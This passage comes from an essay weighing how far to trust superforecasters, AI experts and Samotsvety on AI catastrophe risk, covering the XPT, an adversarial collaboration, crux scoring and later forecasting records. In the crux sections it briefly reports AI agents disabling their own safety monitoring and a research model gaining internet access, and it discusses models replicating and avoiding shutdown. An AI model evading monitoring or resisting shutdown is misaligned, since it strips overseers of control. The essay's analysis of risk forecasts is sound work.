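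Even a factor of 3 is only indirect evidence about AI risk, because it comes from questions about AI progress. It would move an outsider from even odds to 75% confidence that the experts had the better view of progress. She might think there is a one-in-two chance that this carries over to risk, which is higher than the one-in-four chance used for geopolitical skill because these questions are at least about AI. She should then be about 62% confident that the experts are nearer the truth on risk.

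The superforecasters' extinction estimate was about 4.4 times higher when the question assumed AGI by 2070, so correcting a mistake only about whether AGI is coming would raise their estimate by about that much. On a log scale, that is only about a third of the distance from their 0.38% to Samotsvety's 25%. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement he saw in the tournament came from different views of how powerful AI will be this century. That may be right for the gap between superforecasters and experts, but the gap between superforecasters and Samotsvety is much larger.

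The superforecasters lost to domain experts on these questions. Samotsvety didn't answer them as a group, though its faster AI timelines suggest that it might have done well. Trusting the XPT's AI experts would mean accepting a probability well above the superforecasters' but below Samotsvety's estimate for takeover.

The next set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. If he does say so, the result will favor the experts by a factor of 9, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09.

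## Fourth comparison: skeptics and worried experts argue for eight weeks

Damien Laird, who took part in the XPT, said afterwards that his team's engagement seemed to fall off during the tournament, with fewer comments and chat messages. Peter McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. If these complaints are right, the two sides hardly argued, so the XPT's failure to change minds is weak evidence about how good the arguments are.

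The Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, partly to answer such doubts. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened, and a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

### Who argued, and for how long

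The institute recruited eleven skeptics from the XPT, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All had put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI, and all were expected to give more than 10%. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a wider search. It wanted people who could explain the case for worry clearly and didn't require a forecasting record, though several had strong public ones.

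Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and reasonably productive wouldn't count.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Each had to summarize the other's view before the two looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. Institute staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The skeptics were given extra reading on AI risk and three question-and-answer sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. The worried experts presumably knew most of the material already, so the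 project was a better test of whether the skeptics had missed something than of whether the experts had.

The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' from 25% to 20%. That closed a fifth of the gap in percentage points, but only about 8% of it in log odds.

Even this overstates the effect of the arguments. Six worried experts lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six cited as a reason how policymakers and the public reacted to AI that spring, just after GPT-4 came out. Another had come to put more weight on takeovers that don't kill everyone, which isn't clearly good news.

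Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. One who raised theirs started at 0.000001%, then noticed that events over the next seven years had perhaps a 50% chance of changing that number, almost certainly upward. This implied that the number was already too low, so the skeptic multiplied it by ten. The skeptic later revised it again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic", and ended at 0.0001%. This hundredfold increase is negligible in percentage points, and it suggests that the exact number of zeros in the skeptics' estimates doesn't mean much.

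### Why the disagreement lasted

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. The first was that the participants were poorly chosen, hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other. The researchers call their evidence against this "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. Participants put in 25 to 100 hours each, and when a survey asked for the other side's best arguments, their answers mostly matched what that side had written.

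The skeptics' summary of the worried experts' case left out an important argument, that survival requires many things to go right. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that this argument came first on the worried experts' own list.

The skeptics made the reverse argument, saying that extinction requires a long chain of events and so must be improbable. With five independent steps that each have a 50% chance, the probability of a catastrophe is about 3% if catastrophe requires all five, but about 97% if survival does. Multiplying probabilities can't settle which of these starting points to use. One worried participant called the two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

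The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. They often did, but learning the answer to any one of the questions they examined would probably remove only a small part of their disagreement about 2100. A combination of events might remove more, but participants weren't asked how they would respond to several surprises at once.

**Long-term expectations.** There was much better evidence for this third explanation. Both groups thought it likely (skeptics 90%, worried experts 88%) that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the median worried expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Skeptics expected robotics to lag, some important tasks to keep needing people, and companies and governments to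 adopt the technology slowly.

The same difference in timing appears in their forecasts of a broader set of AI-caused harms: extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being.

| When one of these harms first occurs | Skeptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

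(These are medians, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%.)

Someone planning for this century could take the skeptics' 7.6% as a reason for serious concern. It is 76 times their initial estimate for existential catastrophe, and the worried experts' figure for the same harms is less than five times as high. The groups were furthest apart on whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100. The worried experts gave this a 12% chance and the skeptics about 0.02%. The gap was still large for the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, with a median of 32% among the worried experts and 1% among the skeptics.

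The last explanation was a difference in worldview. Skeptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and to distrust theories with many steps. The worried experts tended to start from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out. This difference describes the debate well, but it's less clear that it explains the disagreement. Another commenter on the announcement noted that we would need to know whether the worried experts also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, that could be special pleading. A third commenter suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever their general habits.

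### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, plus four that they spent about an hour on. It then scored each question by how much its answer should be expected to change a person's mind:

Value of information = P(C) × D(if C happens) + P(not C) × D(if C doesn't happen)

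Here C is the event in the question, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's estimate of catastrophe would move. It equals the improvement in logarithmic score that she would expect from replacing her old estimate with the new one, if the new one is right.

A forecaster might give a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would go up to 28%, and if it doesn't, she would go down to 15.7%. By the formula, the question is worth 0.0045 (using base-10 logarithms). Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so this question is worth about 2% as much as certainty. That made it a good question by the project's standards. Even when Rosenberg and colleagues picked the best question for each person, the median was only 5.3% of the value of certainty for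 the worried experts and 9.5% for the skeptics.

Some popular topics scored zero for the median person in both groups. These included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% from 2023 to 2030 and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before deployment.

An event can also be alarming without being a good crux. The skeptics' median estimate would rise to 1.3% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, but they gave this only about a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn little from finding out whether it happened.

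### The best crux, worked through

A second score measured how much closer two people's views should be once they know the answer to a question. The best question on this measure was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Some version of this question was the best available way to reduce disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one worried expert.

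The pair with the median score had the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (worried expert) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two chances of a yes with the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22.2%. Weighting the two possible gaps by this figure gives 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The best crux in the project would therefore be expected to close the gap by about 1 point out of 22.7. (They report 1.2 points, because they measured a 5.35% reduction on their logarithmic scale and applied that percentage to the 22.7.)

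Even that point depends on the compromise figure of 22.2%. If we use Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because her current estimate is already an average over the two possible answers and Blake would hardly move in either case. If we use Blake's 15%, the gap falls to 20.9. So the predicted convergence comes almost entirely from assuming that Yael overestimates the chance of a yes.

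A yes would also widen the gap between these two. The worried experts disagreed about what a yes would mean. One would lower their forecast from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a system that openly demonstrates these abilities is probably aligned. Two skeptics would raise theirs to 5%, from 0.02% and 0.5%.

An outsider can also use the same question to test the forecasters. The median worried expert gave a yes a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%. A yes would therefore favor the worried experts' view of AI's abilities by a Bayes factor of 25, while a no would favor the skeptics' view by a factor of about 1.3.

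### Where the cruxes stand in late 2026

Most of the questions run until 2030, but a few can already be answered. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of yes: worried experts | Chance of yes: skeptics | Worried experts' risk if yes / no | Skeptics' risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
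| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, get resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |

The mathematics question has in effect resolved as yes. Its list included the Millennium Prize problems, and in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The skeptics had thought a yes twice as likely as the worried experts had, so the result favors the skeptics by a factor of 2. But neither group thought it mattered much for risk. An outsider who took this striking achievement as support for the high estimate would be drawing a conclusion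 that the worried experts had not drawn in 2023.

The forecasting question is close because the best AI systems are now roughly level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, but it concerns a contest in 2030.

The question about disabling an AI may be closer still. It counts behavior such as hacking or getting around a developer's controls. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), ABC News described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. A strict judge could say a pause isn't an attempt to disable or destroy a system. A yes would favor the worried experts by a factor of 6.

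There is also some evidence on the best crux. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy...* (2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help. But the network had no active defenders, and breaking in doesn't show that a model can replicate or resist shutdown. The crux question requires an evaluator to find all three abilities under realistic conditions.

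### What an onlooker can infer

The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, so their low estimates are hard to blame on ignorance. But this result adds less new evidence than it seems to, because the superforecasters who read Carlsmith's report had already kept their estimates low, and at least one of the skeptics had also answered the questions about that report. An outsider shouldn't treat the two results as independent.

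The skeptics' persistence also doesn't show that they are right, since the worried experts heard the best opposing arguments too and mostly kept their views. If people who are wrong tend to be stubborn, we would expect neither group to move, whichever is nearer the truth. Stubbornness is common even among scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of them reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, while 24% reported no shift and about 41% said it was complicated. Those collaborations can produce new data, whereas the AI participants mostly had only each other's arguments.

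The way participants were selected also made the disagreement likely to persist. The institute chose skeptics whose forecasts had stayed below 1% through months of the XPT, which excluded anyone those discussions had persuaded.

One commenter on the announcement disagreed that the result was so balanced. They argued that if smart people with good predictive records hear an argument and still end up nowhere near its conclusion, that is an extremely strong sign the argument isn't good enough. They added that the worried experts had more at stake, because being right would make them some of the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising their estimate to 2% or 3%. This difference in motives gives an outsider some reason to lean toward the skeptics. But the failure to persuade is an extremely strong sign only if skill at short-range forecasting carries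 over to judging arguments about unprecedented technology, and the outsider doesn't know whether it does.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with the same prior beliefs can't keep disagreeing once their estimates, and their rationality, are common knowledge. The participants still disagreed after seeing each other's estimates for weeks, so they must have started from different prior beliefs or doubted each other's reasoning.

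The cruxes suggest that doubt played a large part. Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative one for the worried experts was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates of the risk had halved. The experts' median estimate would be 6% if so and about 32% if not. The median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change either way. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether, in 2030, the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk of AI extinction at 5% or more. Each group was already deferring to people like themselves, so an outsider who copies either group's choice of authorities will end up with that group's answer.

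The project is also an imperfect stand-in for the choice between superforecasters and Samotsvety. The institute selected most of the skeptics for their proven forecasting skill and the worried side for its knowledge of AI. An outsider who sides with the skeptics because of their records is relying on the same credential as before, and the eight weeks of argument have added little to it. The two sides would have been more evenly matched in forecasting skill if Samotsvety's members had been on the worried side.

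## Fifth comparison: records on questions about AI

An outsider might care more about a forecaster's record on AI than about their record on wars and elections. In the XPT, a small test of this kind, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the AI progress that happened. Several other contests have scored forecasts about AI since 2021, including one whose entrants were mostly worried about catastrophe. Such records can help an outsider decide which side to defer to only if one side has forecast AI better than the other and that skill carries over to the part of the risk they disagree about.

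### A year of forecasts by mostly worried people

AI Digest, a website that publishes AI explainers, ran a survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 about what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mainly through social media and a newsletter (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Eli Lifland of Samotsvety decided how the questions resolved, so he kept his own place on the leaderboard anonymous.

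Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analyzed the results. About 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that its effect on humanity would be extremely bad. That outcome is broader than extinction and has no deadline, so their answers aren't comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38% or Samotsvety's 25%. Still, this is a rare large sample of worried people with scored forecasts.

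| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
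| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological and nuclear risk level to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
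| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | Medium | 40% | Not resolved |

The median forecasts for benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) were good. They were almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a bit high for SWE-bench Verified, and low for Cybench and OSWorld. Even people who expected fast progress were, if anything, slightly too cautious. The Cybench forecast was low partly because the survey listed 35% as the best score so far, when the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%.

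The near-perfect 40% forecast on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it combines two groups that erred in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24%, while the survey was open. People who answered before the announcement gave a median below 24%, and people who answered afterwards guessed somewhat too high.

Respondents did worse on questions about the wider world. Revenue was almost twice what they expected, only partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold, to about $31 billion. Respondents also expected more than three times as much public concern as there was.

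On the three risk levels that resolved, the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Without the chemical, biological and nuclear question, the score is 0.14. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had rewritten its risk framework.

Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 77% of these ranges contained it, though only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. So the people who gave ranges were fairly well calibrated, but they were a minority of respondents.

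### Accuracy by timelines, but not by risk

Epoch AI compared the scores of people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, where higher is better. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

This looks like a real tie, because the survey was big enough to detect a large difference. A gap of 0.073 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 0.085, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.09 in favor of people with short timelines to 0.24 in favor of the others. If about 400 people answered and split evenly, the gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation.

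One reason for the tie is that people who expect the same benchmark scores can disagree about what those scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI attributes much of his disagreement with Lifland to their different views on how closely benchmark scores track progress toward human-level AI. They could therefore forecast next year's scores equally well and still disagree about timelines.

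Comparing accuracy by forecasters' views on AI risk would be more useful to the novice. Binksmith and colleagues asked respondents about risk partly to learn whether worried or unworried people forecast best, and they charted how the groups' forecasts differed. But the published analyses seem to compare accuracy only by timelines. Timelines are a poor substitute, since someone can expect human-level AI in 2029 and still think it will probably go well.

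The leaderboard provides limited evidence. Ajeya Cotra came third, although she notes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she answered on December 13, before o3 was announced. Peter Wildeford came 14th. Three AI Futures Project staff, who expect AI to advance quickly, came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

These are good results, and they show that people who worry about AI can forecast it well, though not that they forecast it better than others. If risk estimates had nothing to do with skill, about 12 of the top 16 forecasters would still have given more than 10%, because three quarters of the field did. The remaining quarter may also have included very few people with estimates as low as the XPT superforecasters'.

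### What earlier contests found

Samotsvety has its own scored AI forecast, which was inaccurate. In 2021, a Berkeley research group commissioned forecasts of AI scores on several tests through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each test. For June 2022, the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, two of the tests that the XPT later used. The results were 50.3% and 67.5%, both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges.

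Small prizes and a restrictive website might explain some of this, but neither applies to Samotsvety. The researcher behind the contest paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, and its members could enter any range they liked. AI's score in mid-2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety had given only about a one-in-four chance that AI would do better by 2026. The superforecasters made the same kind of mistake in the XPT.

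But a single result can be unlucky. The 50.3% score came out on the day the question resolved. A day earlier, the best score was around 7%, and the Hypermind forecast would have looked a little too high.

The Metaculus crowd did much better in the next round. In July 2022, it forecast MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, and both results fell well within its expectations. Metaculus users have put the chance of AI nearly wiping out humanity at about 1%. This is some evidence that forecasters can predict AI benchmarks well without giving a high estimate of risk, though different users answer each question.

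Metaculus has been less impressive on AI questions in general. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed 69 resolved questions from a tournament commissioned by Open Philanthropy. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of AI papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias toward fast or slow progress. On a scale where spreading probability evenly over the whole range scores zero, the average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of the same type. This suggests that AI questions are hard or that forecasters didn't try very hard at them.

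Some of those measures have little to do with AI risk. Prieto points out that one question was about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

AI experts can also underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP survey from late 2025, in which the median expert forecast a top score of 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast, although the measure is noisy because that score means solving 5 of only 15 problems.

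### Forecasts about AI and biology

People who know a subject well can still misjudge what AI will do in it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Most of them didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

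The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. An expert who had known how good AI was about to become might therefore have given an estimate five times higher. This looks like a strong reason to trust people who expect AI to improve quickly.

A later experiment had the opposite result. It tested whether AI models help novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to reconstruct a virus. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted three core tasks, some with the internet alone and some with AI models as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast how many novices would complete all three.

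| | Success with the internet alone | Success with the internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were closer to the truth than the virologists, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Every group's median forecast was too high for the novices who had AI models, who did no better than the novices without them. So forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test and then overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. The second kind of error may matter more, because an AI catastrophe would have to happen in the real world.

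Parry and colleagues also compared forecasters' accuracy with their risk estimates, a comparison missing from the AI Digest survey's published results. Their full sample gave a median 0.3% chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, while the 15 most accurate forecasters gave 0.18%. This slightly favors people with low estimates, but ten of those 15 were superforecasters, who made up only 39% of the sample. If superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts here, as they did in the XPT, the lower figure may reflect group membership more than skill.

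The 0.3% comes from a survey that took place months after o3 had matched the virologists, the result that experts in the first study had said would raise their estimate to 1.5%. The respondents and the definition of an outbreak were somewhat different, so this isn't a direct test, but it suggests that people may be surprised by AI's abilities without becoming much more worried.

### What kind of question AI risk is

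Some people think AI knowledge should count most. Anyone who follows the news picks up a rough idea of how governments behave, but not of how AI systems learn or why they might pursue the wrong goals. Superforecasters also can't get their usual base rates from AI systems that don't exist yet.

The opposing view is that AI could cause extinction only by winning a struggle against humanity. Who would win depends on armies, weapons and how governments act in a crisis, and people who build language models have no special knowledge of these. Superforecasters have a record on geopolitical questions, and they can read what AI experts write about the technical side.

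General evidence about experts and forecasters doesn't settle which forecasters to defer to on AI risk. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), co-written by Samotsvety's Misha Yagudin, examines a famous claim that top amateurs beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. The original comparison used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than the analysts'. A fairer comparison reduced the amateurs' advantage to 10%, which wasn't statistically significant. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds the evidence on long-run forecasts scant but consistent with preferring superforecasters to domain experts. It cites a study of two-to-nine-year forecasts about economic development programs, in which superforecasters' best guesses were about as accurate as academics', but their ranges were better.

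AI researchers seem to have no special talent for forecasting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of them, cautions that their expertise is in AI rather than forecasting, and that small changes in a question's wording can shift their answers a lot. It still argues that their forecasts can be useful, because the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate.

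Perhaps the novice should look for people with both forecasting skill and subject expertise, though such people disagree about AI risk too. IFP reports that on 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters were 3% better than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. On AI risk, the ten superforecasters who described themselves as AI experts gave Carlsmith's conclusion a median probability of 0.15%, while Lifland, who has worked in AI research, gave it 30%.

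### Who has a record on each part of the risk

Both views about the relevant domain are partly right, because AI risk combines several questions. For AI to kill most people, it must become powerful enough and pursue goals that people didn't intend, people must fail to stop it, and the result must be deadly. A forecaster could be good at predicting one of these and bad at predicting another.

| Part of the risk | Nearest scored questions | Who has a relevant record |
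|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores, AI revenue | AI experts, ahead of superforecasters in the XPT; Samotsvety has little, and its MATH forecast was poor |
| Misalignment | Almost none | Nobody |
| Human response | Wars, elections, policy | Superforecasters and Samotsvety, with no clear winner |
| Lethality | Epidemics, biological attacks | General forecasters and some biology experts, but only for much smaller disasters |

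**Capability** is the only part on which AI experts have a clear advantage over superforecasters. Even here, forecasters' scores come from questions about benchmarks, and nobody has a record of predicting when AGI arrives. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". They add that people with similar training, working at the same organization with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

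**Misalignment.** The AI Digest question about model autonomy doesn't test forecasts of misalignment, because OpenAI's risk level measured what a model could do without human help, and a capable model may have good goals. The Berkeley contest did test one safety property, whether image-recognition systems could resist deliberate attempts to fool them. Forecasters expected 70.4% and the result was 66.6%, so this resistance improved more slowly than they expected, while abilities improved faster. One result on image recognition is very weak evidence about whether future AI will seek power.

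Superforecasters and Samotsvety's members both have good records on how governments behave. Both records are weakest on events that differ sharply from the past. US intelligence agencies were warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from early December 2021, but Metaculus users gave it less than a 50% chance until mid-February, according to IFP. The agencies had secret information. People inside AI companies may have a similar advantage over both groups, at least on how dangerous the next system is.

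The worried respondents to the AI Digest survey expected much more public concern about technology than there was. On this question they overestimated how strongly society would react to danger, although critics might suspect worried people of underestimating it.

**Lethality.** General forecasters have done fairly well on epidemics. Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting US Covid cases and deaths. But no scored question has involved the death of close to 10% of humanity. Lethality also matters much less for Samotsvety's takeover estimate.

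A forecasting record on AI benchmarks is most useful when the groups disagree mainly about capability. Lifland and the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report disagree mainly about what happens after people deploy AI systems. Multiplying their probabilities for the report's first three premises, which cover timelines, incentives and the difficulty of alignment, gives 44% for Lifland and 42% for the superforecasters. Multiplying their probabilities for the last three, which cover what happens after deployment, gives 68% and 0.5%. They differ most on whether people could contain the damage, and benchmark forecasts have little bearing on that question.

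The XPT superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance. Their poor forecasts of AI progress are a good reason to think that this number was too low, as was their 0.38% for extinction, which partly rests on it. But this objection is much weaker against forecasts that assume AGI by 2070. On that assumption, Samotsvety still gave existential catastrophe a 38% chance, while Good Judgment's superforecasters gave it 6%. Neither group has a scored record on AI that a novice could use to decide which of them to believe.

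## Sixth comparison: how each group's forecasts have moved since 2022

An outsider can see how forecasters have changed their minds without waiting until 2100. If the superforecasters have moved toward Samotsvety's view since 2022, Samotsvety may have been closer to the truth from the start, while movement the other way would favor the superforecasters. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved fairly clearly in Samotsvety's favor, but there is much less evidence on risk.

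### Why a good forecaster's revisions are hard to predict

Suppose a forecaster gives an event 10% today but is sure that she will give it 20% next year. She already has a reason to say 20%, so her 10% is a mistake. More generally, if a forecaster is calibrated (events that she gives 10% happen about 10% of the time), then:

Estimate now = average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one

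A run of moves in one direction isn't always an error. For an unlikely event with a deadline, the estimate should fall slightly in each quiet year and very occasionally jump. If Samotsvety's 25% estimate for AI takeover by 2100 came from a constant yearly risk, it should have fallen to about 24% by 2026 without any other news. Repeated increases from a low estimate are more suspicious.

Even a big rise in a forecast is only moderate evidence that the earlier forecast was wrong. A calibrated forecaster who starts at 13% can reach 60% at most 22% of the time. The event happens in 60% of the cases where she says 60%, so if she got there more often, it would happen more than 13% of the time overall.

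### When superforecasters expect AGI

The XPT superforecasters started low, giving a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists.

LEAP surveys a standing panel of more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026. The median superforecaster put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, if it comes, expected it in 2047. The median expert gave the same chance but expected it in 2050.

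The LEAP figures below for earlier dates multiply that 80% by the chance of AGI arriving by each year if it comes at all.

| Forecasters | When asked | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | 32% by 2042, 73% by 2100 |
| XPT superforecasters | Survey after the XPT | 13% by 2070 |
| Superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report | May 2023 | 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070, 60% by 2100 |
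| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | 40% by 2047, 80% by 2100 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, 80% by 2100 |

The LEAP superforecasters of 2026 are close to where Samotsvety was in 2022, but the rows come from different questions. The XPT survey's definition covered human labor of every kind, while LEAP's covers only non-physical work. LEAP counts a system as AGI if it beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labor. This definition is probably easier to meet than XPT's, which accounts for some of the rise.

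A question's wording can greatly affect the forecast. In the XPT survey, the same superforecasters gave only a 3.75% chance by 2070 to "transformative AI", defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a single year. LEAP's 80% is not a forecast of explosive economic growth.

The questions also resolve differently. LEAP's question resolves as yes if more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists, so panelists are partly forecasting each other's votes. The XPT's question about 2030 depends on one philosopher's judgment.

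The 13% and 40% forecasts for AGI by 2070 also came from different superforecasters, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out around then and may explain part of the rise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found in LEAP's early results that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts. With that much disagreement, changing who is on a panel could easily move its median.

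Suppose anyway that superforecasters really did go from 13% to about 60% for AGI by 2070. (LEAP's experts imply 60% by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year is slightly earlier.) In odds, that is a tenfold rise. They must therefore think that the news since 2022 was ten times more probable if AGI is coming by 2070 than if it isn't. We can use this to compare two views from 2022:

- At 13%, the news had a relative probability of 0.13 × 10 + 0.87 × 1, or about 2.2.
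- At 50%, which is roughly Samotsvety's figure for 2070 if we interpolate, it had a relative probability of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5.

The Bayes factor is about 2.5 in favor of Samotsvety's view of timing. This is close to the factor of about 3 by which the XPT's benchmark questions favored the experts over the superforecasters. Both come from the same fast progress, so an outsider who has already counted the benchmarks shouldn't count the revision as well.

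### The same people, nine months apart

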